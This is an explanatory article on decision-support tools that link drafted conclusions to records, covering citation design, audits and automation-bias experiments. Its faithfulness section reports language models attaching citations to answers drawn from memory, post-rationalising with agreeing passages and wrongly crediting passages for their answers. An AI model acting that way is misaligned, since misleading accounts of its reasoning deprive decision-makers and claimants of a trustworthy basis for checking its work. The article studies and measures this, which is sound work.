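# Decision-support tools that link conclusions to evidence: their effects on human judgement and responsibility

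## What an evidence-linked decision tool is

An evidence-linked decision tool is software that prepares a conclusion for a person with the authority to decide and links it to the records that supposedly support it. It is one of a wider group of decision-support tools, which prepare material, a recommendation or a draft and leave the decision to someone else. Courts, arbitral bodies and public agencies have begun to use them. The American Arbitration Association's system drafts a proposed award with citations to the record, and a human arbitrator then revises and issues the award, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025). The UK Home Office uses one tool to summarise cases and another to search policy in every asylum decision, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026).

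An evidence-linked decision tool has four parts: a file of records, a conclusion, links between the two, and a person who decides. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025), a US federal judge, describes trying one on a case he had presided over, a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The file was about a thousand documents from the case, which the litigation-software company Merlin loaded onto a secure site. When his chambers asked how curbside voting works in Texas, the tool wrote several paragraphs within seconds and cited pages and lines of testimony throughout. Clicking a citation opened the transcript with the passage highlighted. The judge used the answer as a starting point for finding testimony. He tried the tool for drafting only after his chambers had published their own findings on the claims in question.

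Here, a record is any document or passage that a decision may be based on, and an evidence link is a pointer from a stated conclusion to a record. Checking means opening the linked record and comparing it with the conclusion.

### How the links are made

Most current tools write their responses with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024), a paper on answering questions about a single long document, defines the task. The document is divided into segments, such as paragraphs, and the response is made up of statements. For each statement, the tool must find evidence in the document that makes the sentence "according to [the evidence], [the statement]" true. Tools differ mainly in whether they look for the evidence before or after they write the statements.

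In the first design, the tool searches the file for the few passages most relevant to the user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages and marks which one each sentence draws on. If the search misses a passage, the information in it can't appear in the answer unless the model gets it from elsewhere.

The second design reverses the steps. The model writes a complete answer without citations, and the tool then searches for passages that fit it. Some versions, such as RARR, which *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes, then edit the parts of the answer that the evidence does not support. Without this editing step, the tool only has to find something that fits each sentence. It does not have to look for passages that contradict the sentence, and the records it finds played no part in the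 writing.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 research papers. Among the approaches that draw on evidence from outside the model's training, 58% retrieved evidence before writing the answer and 18% wrote the answer first. Another 20% had the user supply the evidence in the prompt, and 4% let the model decide when to search as it wrote. These are shares of research methods, not of products on sale. One class of system that *ExpertQA* (2023) tested used a cruder method, in which the model wrote web addresses from memory without searching.

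Real products can add steps between the source and the conclusion. In Rodriguez's first drafting test, the Merlin tool used a language model to write 1,685 summaries covering every uploaded document, and then to write a 12-page narrative from those summaries. Only two or three of the pages were relevant to his question. A link in such a draft may open the original transcript, but the model wrote the linked sentence from a summary of that transcript.

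Whether it is better to cite while writing or afterwards seems to depend on the task. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two on four sets of test questions. On one set of general questions, the more elaborate method of citing afterwards covered 75% of the sources in the answer key, against 37% for citing while writing, and it also scored higher on correctness (42% against 21%). On a set of factual claims, citing while writing scored higher on correctness (94% against 75%) but much lower on coverage (27% against 74%). The results on factual claims are hard to interpret, because correctness depends partly on recall, which the paper defines almost exactly as it defines coverage. Nearly all the methods ran on one small model, so the error rates are a poor guide to today's products. The finding most likely to apply to those products is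 that adding a search step helped more than anything else, whether the tool cited during or after writing.

### Files, literature, summaries and scores

A tool that links to a case file draws on a limited set of documents, so someone could in principle read the whole file and count what the tool left out.

Nobody can do that with a link to outside literature. Doctors see this kind of link in prescribing alerts that open a drug handbook, and researchers see it in answer engines, which are search tools that write an answer and cite papers. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual citation in an answer engine is a bare number or label. The reader learns almost nothing about the evidence in the source until she opens it, and the source may itself rely on another paper.

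When Rodriguez used Merlin, the tool had the case file but no legal database, and the parties disagreed about which legal standard applied to the free-speech claim. Its draft applied the same standard he had chosen, but he suspects it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs than the defendants. A link to a brief looks just like a link to testimony, even though a trial record can establish what a witness said but not which legal test governs the case.

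Without links, a reader who sees in a summary that a claimant can stand for long periods has to search the medical notes to find out who wrote that and when. A bare score gives her even less to work from. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review, and the department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). On its own, a flag from such a model shows an officer which claim to review but not which record to start with.

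A link makes it much easier to check whether a given passage supports a given sentence, but no easier to find passages that the tool never linked.

### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can produce two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A commission error is acting on the tool's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary information, as when a doctor withholds a safe medicine because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a harmful dose because no alert appeared. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built both situations into a simulated prescribing system for medical students.

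One of Skitka's experiments produced both errors. Eighty students worked through simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, an error that hardly occurred without the aid. Even so, the aid helped on most events, and students who had it gave more correct responses overall (88.67 against 83.68).

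Three further terms describe how a person's use of the tool turns out:

- **Over-reliance** is following the tool when it is wrong: a benefit officer signs a drafted refusal that the medical evidence does not justify.
- **Under-reliance** is rejecting the tool when it is right: a doctor dismisses an accurate computer-generated diagnosis, an example from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024).
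- **Appropriate reliance** is following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong: an officer signs the sound drafts in her pile and corrects the faulty ones.

It helps to distinguish automation bias, which concerns how someone reached a decision, from over-reliance, which concerns whether following the tool was a mistake. Some writers treat them as the same thing. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. An officer who signs every draft unread shows automation bias even in a week when every draft is correct. Conversely, an officer may search the whole file, weigh it, and still wrongly agree with the draft. People may also open the records without weighing them. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice although they had looked at all the information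 they needed to reject it.

Researchers also disagree about which cases count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice, while another ten looked only at cases where the person's first decision differed from the advice. Suppose an officer has already settled on a wrongful refusal and then opens the tool's draft, which is also a refusal. The first method counts this as over-reliance, but the second leaves it out because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, when a person and a tool agree from the start, the final decision does not reveal whether the person relied on the tool. The first method, which defines over-reliance as following the tool when it is wrong, is simpler to apply but will count some people who would have made the same mistake alone.

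### An invented disability file

In an invented case, a woman applies for a disability benefit. Her file contains 12 passages that bear on whether she can work, of which 7 suggest that she can and 5 suggest that she cannot. The tool drafts a refusal with 10 findings and 14 links. Several links lead to the same passage, so together they reach only 9 distinct passages, and 2 of those are irrelevant to her ability to work.

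| Passages | In the file | Reached by a link |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest she can work | 7 | 6 |
| Suggest she cannot work | 5 | 1 |
| All relevant passages | 12 | 7 |
| Irrelevant passages | not counted | 2 |

Coverage is the share of the relevant records, for and against, that the tool shows. Here it is 7 out of 12, or about 58%, but this overall figure doesn't show the imbalance between the two sides. The tool shows 6 of the 7 passages that favour refusal (86%) and only 1 of the 5 that favour the claimant (20%).

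Suppose the claims officer opens all 14 links and reads each passage carefully. She will find that two are irrelevant, but she will miss the other four passages in the claimant's favour because no link leads to them. If she decides without them, she has made an omission error. The refusal may still be right, because passages differ in strength, and a thorough report from one specialist might outweigh seven brief notes, whichever side it supports.

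The setting is close to existing practice. The US Social Security Administration's inventory of AI systems, SSA (2024), includes IMAGEN, a tool for finding relevant clinical content in medical records. The agency also plans to flag potential issues in its adjudicators' reasons for decisions, according to *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, a page from the US government's Technology Modernization Fund (TMF). Missing favourable evidence also has a real counterpart. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* (2026) describes an April 2026 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs on 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and had incomplete evidence summaries. FedScoop does not say whether those documents linked to evidence, so they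 are comparable only in what they left out.

The invented file raises three questions. Do the links help the officer decide more cases correctly than she would with the file alone, or with the same draft and no links? Do they steer her, so that a 6-to-1 selection leads her to a refusal she would not have reached from all 12 passages? And if she signs, whose decision is the refusal? For its own system, the American Arbitration Association declares that every award remains the human arbitrator's. In the invented case, the officer's signature would look the same whether she had searched and weighed the file herself or had only found nothing to object to in the draft.

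## What a link between a conclusion and a record shows

When the claims officer clicks a link in the draft refusal and a highlighted passage opens, she learns that the record exists and what it is about. She may also assume that the passage supports the finding, that the tool reached the finding by reading it, and that nothing important in the file points the other way. Those are different things, and a draft can have some of them without the rest. It helps to separate five properties:

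1. Existence: there is such a record.
2. Relevance: the record bears on the question the officer has to decide.
3. Support: the record, read on its own, bears out the finding.
4. Faithfulness: the record is what actually led the tool to the finding.
5. Coverage: taken together, the links lead to the relevant records in the file, for and against.

A link must first point to a record that exists, since a link to nothing can't have any of the other properties. For example, a draft might have 13 sound links and one link to an occupational therapist's report that nobody wrote. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (content that a model made up), 1,264 of them from 2026. Software can catch this failure quickly. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a program can look up a medical paper's PubMed number in under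 ten seconds, while a person needs two to five minutes to trace an author-and-year reference and confirm that the paper supports the claim.

A link can also be accurate but useless. The draft might state the claimant's address and link to her application form. The form exists, it supports the sentence, and the tool copied the address from it, but her address has no bearing on whether she can work. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from question answering. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is a design in which the tool searches before it writes.) The question was how long a character in *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer had citations on the word "novel" and on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", the part that answered the question.

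A link can lead to a record that is on the right subject but does not support the finding. Suppose the tool drafts a finding that the claimant can stand for long periods and links it to a note in which her physiotherapist wrote that she can stand for ten minutes. The note is real and highly relevant, and the tool did draw on it, but the finding misstates it. People make this mistake without software too. A short letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the letter has been cited more than 1,700 times, often for the claim that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citing works acknowledged that the letter concerned only hospital settings.

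A source whose words match a conclusion may still not support it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a legal authority supports a proposition also depends on jurisdiction, date and procedural stage. Kambhamettu and colleagues use a separate marking for sources that cite the evidence but do not contain it.

Faithfulness is harder to picture because readers can't tell from the text when it is missing. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from a retrieved document or produced it from its training and then cited a document that happened to agree. They call the second process post-rationalisation. In the disability file, a model might draw on its training to write that recovery from the claimant's operation usually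 takes six weeks, and then cite a letter in which her surgeon wrote exactly that.

Coverage is a property of the whole set of links. All 14 links in the draft could have the other four properties even if the draft left out four of the five passages in the claimant's favour. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats omissions and unsupported claims as separate faults for reviewers to look for.

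### Recall, precision and coverage

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of findings fully supported by their links. Citation precision is the share of links that support the finding they accompany. Suppose a reviewer of the invented draft refusal judges that 8 of its 10 findings are fully supported and that 11 of its 14 links support their finding. Those judgements and the passage counts from the file give the draft the following scores.

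| Measure | Count in the draft | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 8 of 10 findings | 0.80 |
| Citation precision | 11 of 14 links | 0.79 |
| Coverage, all relevant passages | 7 of 12 passages | 0.58 |
| Coverage, passages in the claimant's favour | 1 of 5 passages | 0.20 |

The developer can raise recall and precision to 1.00 without adding any passages. Suppose the three bad links all belong to the two unsupported findings. If the tool deletes those findings and their links, recall becomes 8 out of 8 and precision 11 out of 11, but the draft still shows at most one of the five passages in the claimant's favour. A refusal with one finding and one sound link would also have perfect recall and precision, even if it covered only 1 of the 12 passages (8%) and none of the claimant's five.

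Recall is calculated as a share of the findings the tool wrote, and precision as a share of the links it made, so neither figure falls when the tool leaves something out. Coverage is calculated as a share of the relevant material in the file, so someone has to read the file and decide what is relevant. That takes a lot of work, which is probably why audits report coverage so much less often.

The term "recall" can mislead, because in research on search engines it usually means something close to coverage. *ProvenAI* (2026), for instance, defines recall as the share of the supporting documents in an answer key that the tool cited. This still differs from coverage as defined here, because the key leaves out evidence against the conclusion.

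### What audits of citations have found

Some audits rate the cited sources without measuring whether they support the claims attached to them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine conversational systems in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references. They scored the references out of 20 for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, at 15.48 each, and Hunyuan-TurboS scored lowest, at 11.65. An up-to-date page from a reputable publisher would score well even if it did not support the sentence beside it. The number of references also means little, since Claude gave exactly ten every time, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed setting.

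*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter audit in medicine. The researchers gave 14 language models 222 synthetic clinical questions and relevant sections from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software confirmed that each quotation was in the guideline, and a language model then judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases, although both annotators had co-written the paper.

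Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5 mini had the highest citation recall, the share of claims fully supported by their quotations, at 78.3%.

Where Opus 5 fell short, the quotation nearly always supported only part of the claim. One answer included advice to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. A clinician who checked the quotation could have confirmed the drug and the dose but not the timing, because it gave no starting week. Zhang and colleagues then had a language model search the guideline sections that Opus 5 had received, and the missing support it found raised the figure to 85.1%. So the main weakness was in which passages the model quoted. Most models improved with explicit instructions to provide quotations covering every point, though a gap remained. The test was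 also favourable to the models, because the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers some of the question of coverage. The study put 303 questions to nine public tools as they stood in August 2025. Some of the tools were answer engines, and others were "deep research" tools, which search the web in many steps and write long cited reports. For the 168 questions on matters of public debate, the researchers called an answer one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against.

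GPT-5's deep-research mode did well on support, with 79.1% of its citations backing the statement they accompanied and only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacking backing in any source it listed. Yet 54.7% of its answers to the debate questions were one-sided. This is the same pattern as in the invented refusal, but in a real product. One-sidedness is a crude measure of coverage, however, because an answer needs only a single opposing sentence to avoid being counted as one-sided. In GPT-5's ordinary web search, only 31.4% of citations backed their statements. All the support figures are rough, because the language model that judged support agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62).

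*Commit or Abstain?* cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of which vendors had marketed as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Such errors can occur even when the cited authority is real. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examined 16 instances in which Westlaw's AI tool wrongly reported that a state lets employers make voluntary contributions to lower the rate they pay. For Alabama and Florida, the tool cited real regulations, but these covered protesting or appealing a rate and did not authorise such contributions. Automatic checkers may not help much, because language models that check legal citations tend to accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page, according to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026).

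Comparing error rates between audits is risky because "citation accuracy" can mean several things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which deep-research tools scored between 78% and 94% for citation accuracy, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The gap between counting contradicted claims and counting claims that lack full support is wider still, so a buyer learns very little about support from a low contradiction rate. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* checked 200 citations from the system it presents and found that 1.0% of the cited abstracts contradicted the claim. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the quotations contradicted only 2 of about 7,000 claims, but several models fully supported fewer than 40% of theirs.

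### How researchers test faithfulness

Faithful and unfaithful links look alike, so researchers change the records and check whether the answer changes. The simplest method is to remove a record. *ProvenAI* removes a retrieved document and checks whether the answer or its citations change. If either does, the document had some influence. If neither does, the result is ambiguous, because the document may have played no part or another document may have contained the same fact.

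Altering the record can often show whether a model used it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) started from answers that shared a number, often a year, with the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory. Across six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

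These rates depend on the details of the test. For one model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Perhaps a wildly wrong date made the passages less believable. An earlier version of the test left the original number in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model reported the false number but also gave the correct one and flagged that the source seemed wrong. The researchers had not planned for this behaviour, but a careful officer would want it from a drafting tool.

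Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, a 2024 model built for cited answers, by planting evidence. They took a phrase of a few words to which the model had attached a citation, added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document, they inferred that it was matching words rather than reporting where its answer came from. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, in 55% when it had already cited the document for something else, and in 57% when it had judged the document relevant but never cited it. The paper's abstract gives 57% as an upper figure for unfaithful citations, which overstates the result. That figure is the rate at which the model cited a planted phrase in the kind of document where it did so most often, and it doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations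 that are unfaithful.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a legal version of the test, which kept the facts of a case and swapped the legal authority. For example, a model might be asked whether the facts breach the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and then whether the same facts breach the ban on torture. Seven open models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses, but their verdicts changed with the authority in only 30.0% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

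Two provisions can properly lead to the same result, so an unchanged verdict is not always a fault. Rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts on one set of cases, so a change does not always show that the model relied on the provision. Each comparison used only about 30 cases per model, which makes the study better evidence that a model can name an authority without depending on it than of how often this happens.

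*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) suggests that the officer cannot rely on asking the tool what it used. On one benchmark, a model credited a passage for its answer in 98% of cases where the passage had influenced the answer, and in 65% of cases where it had not. Special training reduced the rate of false credit to between 21% and 38%.

Checking whether a passage supports a sentence does not reveal whether the model used that passage either. Abbas and colleagues tried a standard automatic support checker on their cases, and it did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. They attribute this to the model choosing a passage that agrees with what it has already written. But they had removed the original number from every passage in their test, so a careful checker should have noticed the mismatch, and the checker was partly at fault. Their explanation fits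 an unaltered file better, because there the passage does agree with the sentence, and comparing the two cannot show that the model never used the passage.

All the tests that change the records require running the tool again on an altered file. An agency or a developer can do this for a sample of cases, but an officer with one finished draft in front of her cannot.

### Whether the tool's route to a conclusion matters

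One might object that the officer does not need the link to be faithful. A decision needs good grounds, and the surgeon's letter is just as good a ground whether the model read it before writing the sentence or found it afterwards. Similarly, a lawyer who forms a view before looking for authority can still file a sound brief, because the court will judge the authority rather than when she found it.

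This seems right when the officer reads the records, weighs them herself and has seen enough evidence on both sides to do so. The tool has then served as an index, and a passage is no weaker as evidence because the tool found it in an odd way. But people often do not open the links, and even an officer who opens every link sees only what the tool selected.

The objection fails if the officer treats the links as confirmation of the draft. As Abbas and colleagues point out, a passage that agrees with a claim but did not produce it does not confirm that claim. The invented file has passages on both sides, so a tool that writes first and searches afterwards could find links for a refusal or an award, and the officer would see a well-referenced draft either way. Each passage keeps whatever weight it has as evidence about the claimant, but the tool's ability to find it gives her no extra reason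 to think the refusal correct.

How the tool reached a finding also matters when the evidence changes. If the physiotherapist corrects her note and the agency runs the tool again, a finding that came from the note should change too, but one that came from the model's training may stay the same, with a link to whichever passage now fits best. An agency choosing a tool for thousands of claims needs the drafts to follow the evidence even in files on which nobody has tested the tool.

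The real cause of a conclusion may also be one nobody would defend. For example, a tool might be biased towards refusing claimants from certain postcodes. Most files contain at least one passage that supports refusal, so the tool could attach a genuine and relevant medical record to nearly every refusal it drafted, and an audit of recall and precision would find nothing wrong. An officer who read the whole file and made her own decision might still reach the right result in that case. But to discover the bias, someone would have to compare drafts across many claimants, or change the postcode in a file and run the tool again.

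## Automation bias and how it is measured

A wrong draft harms the claimant only if the officer follows it. To measure how often a tool leads people into mistakes, researchers need cases with known answers and a comparison group of similar people who decide those cases without the tool.

### The same cases with and without the tool

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows the full design. Each of 120 medical students prescribed for nine invented patients, and every patient's list of medicines included one dangerous prescription. For three patients, the student saw no alerts. For another three, an alert flagged the dangerous prescription. For the remaining three, the system missed the dangerous prescription and flagged a safe medicine instead. The researchers matched patients to conditions at random, so the alerts for the same patient could differ between students. They told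 the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and provided an on-screen drug reference that could settle whether a prescription was dangerous.

| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Automation bias is measured here by comparing students' errors when they received wrong alerts with their errors when they received none. Wrong alerts increased missed dangers by 28.7 percentage points and the omission of safe medicines by 56.9 points. A study that compared wrong alerts only with correct ones would have found a gap of 69.5 points for missed dangers. More than half of that gap would reflect the benefit of correct alerts, which cut missed dangers by 40.8 points compared with no alerts.

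### Over-reliance, under-reliance and agreement

The simplest measures are two rates:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

An agency that logs only how often its officers accept drafts cannot calculate their over-reliance or under-reliance rates, because the log does not show which drafts were right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a tool that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. Suppose the tool drafts 300 yes-or-no decisions, of which 200 are right, and an officer follows 200. Her acceptance rate is the same whichever 200 she follows. If she follows the 200 right ones, she decides every case correctly and both rates are zero. If she follows all 100 wrong drafts and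 only 100 of the right ones, she decides 100 cases correctly, with an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 50%.

The over-reliance rate also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. There were probably many of them in Lyell's experiment, where students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangers. A comparison group corrects for this on average, but it cannot identify the students whom the tool misled. For that, researchers have to record each person's answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* describes two rates that use this first answer:

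- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the tool right, the share in which she switched to the tool's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the tool wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians corrected a wrong answer or gave up a right one after using a tool that links its answers to sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the tool's answer and its citations, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the tool was right, and physicians switched to the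 right answer in 110 of them (64.3%). In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of those (64.6%) and gave it up in 17.

Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and by subtraction, six of those changes happened when the tool was also right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that the simple definition would count these six as under-reliance, while the before-and-after measures leave them out. The six cases show that people sometimes change their answers for reasons other than following the tool.

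Recording a first answer also changes the task. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction and that researchers have access to it, because otherwise they would have nothing to compare the final decision with. But an officer who opens a finished draft has never written down her own view. People may well hold on to an answer they have already given. If so, these experiments would understate over-reliance in offices where the draft comes first.

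### The review of 74 studies

The systematic review by Goddard and colleagues is still a common starting point for estimating the size of automation bias. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reports the review in full. The search found 13,821 papers, of which 74 qualified, mostly from health care and aviation. Most of these studies found that decision support improved performance overall.

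Only four of the 74 studies, all from health care, were similar enough to pool. People who received wrong advice made the corresponding error on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), against 172 of 407 (42%) for people without the advice. Wrong advice thus raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), or roughly 12 percentage points. Three of the studies concerned heart tracings. The fourth fits less well because it compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones, rather than advice with no advice.

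In four other studies, which recorded answers before and after the advice, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Goddard considers such changes the clearest measure of automation bias, although these studies had no control group. The percentages are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was right, so the rate per piece of wrong advice must be higher. In the study with the 6% figure, people gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases, so there was a net benefit.

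The factors with the most evidence for increasing automation bias were trust in the tool and low confidence in one's own judgement. Inexperience, heavy workload, time pressure and advice placed prominently on the screen also seemed to increase it. The evidence on workload is mixed. One study in the review found that harder tasks made people inspect the data more closely, and Lyell and colleagues later found that neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a difference.

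Experience gives limited protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

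Some designs reduced the bias. People relied on a tool more appropriately when it gave an up-to-date confidence level with each piece of advice than when it gave one fixed figure for the whole system. Explaining how the tool reasons helped in one study. Training people and making them accountable for their decisions both had mixed results.

The review also favours giving information over recommendations. It cites, among other evidence, a 2001 study suggesting that displays reporting the state of a system do less harm when they are wrong than displays telling the user what to do. A command lets the user skip working out what the problem is. *Deciphering automation transparency* shows a drawback of removing recommendations. In its experiment, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions. They decided faster and more accurately with recommendations, but were worse at telling when the system's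 information was wrong.

### Trials with planted errors

Researchers have run randomised trials in which professionals receive deliberately wrong advice from a language model. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for one of them, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in evaluating its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

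Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

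These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice the average loss, or some 28 points. But the trial had no group without the model, so the gap combines harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and these figures don't show how the physicians would have done alone.

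A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce this bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training had optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from those of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is consistent with the older finding on confidence levels, but the physicians saw both cues together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

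Planting errors lets researchers measure how people respond to mistakes without waiting for the model to make them. It also makes the tool unusually unreliable, since half its advice is wrong. Goddard reports that people monitor a tool less carefully when it is highly but not perfectly reliable. Physicians might therefore follow a larger share of the wrong recommendations from a tool that errs in one case out of fifty than from one that errs in half.

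### Why people follow wrong output

The four main explanations of automation bias lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer adds evidence links to a draft.

People may follow the tool to save effort. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' view that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all of it. If so, a link that opens the right passage should lead the officer to check more findings and follow fewer wrong ones, because it spares her a search.

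*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that people become complacent about a tool when other tasks compete for their attention. If so, links to evidence should help officers who have time to read them but do little for those with a long queue. Interruptions had no effect in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, which suggests that divided attention is not the complete explanation. However, each interruption was only a single dose calculation, a mild distraction compared with a day in a busy office.

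A third possibility is that people defer to the tool as they would to an expert. Links would then work like credentials, making the officer more likely to accept a draft, right or wrong, even if she never opened the links. There is little evidence that people defer to machines more than to human experts. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants saw numerical predictions about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert. Although participants may have deferred to both, they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and in the third experiment, with civil servants, they were less likely to.

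Finally, people may trust the tool because it is usually right. An officer who reasons this way should respond to links only to the extent that they help her judge whether the draft is correct. Reading the records should make her accept more correct drafts and fewer wrong ones, except where a wrong draft comes with a passage that seems to support it.

Chanda and colleagues' results best fit this last explanation. Their tool was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the physicians rating it found at least one supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others, so support was a reasonable guide to correctness, and the physicians treated it as one. When they were wrong and the tool was right, they switched in 76.9% of cases if they saw support and in 34.0% if they did not. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support,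 but in only 8 of 23 cases with it.

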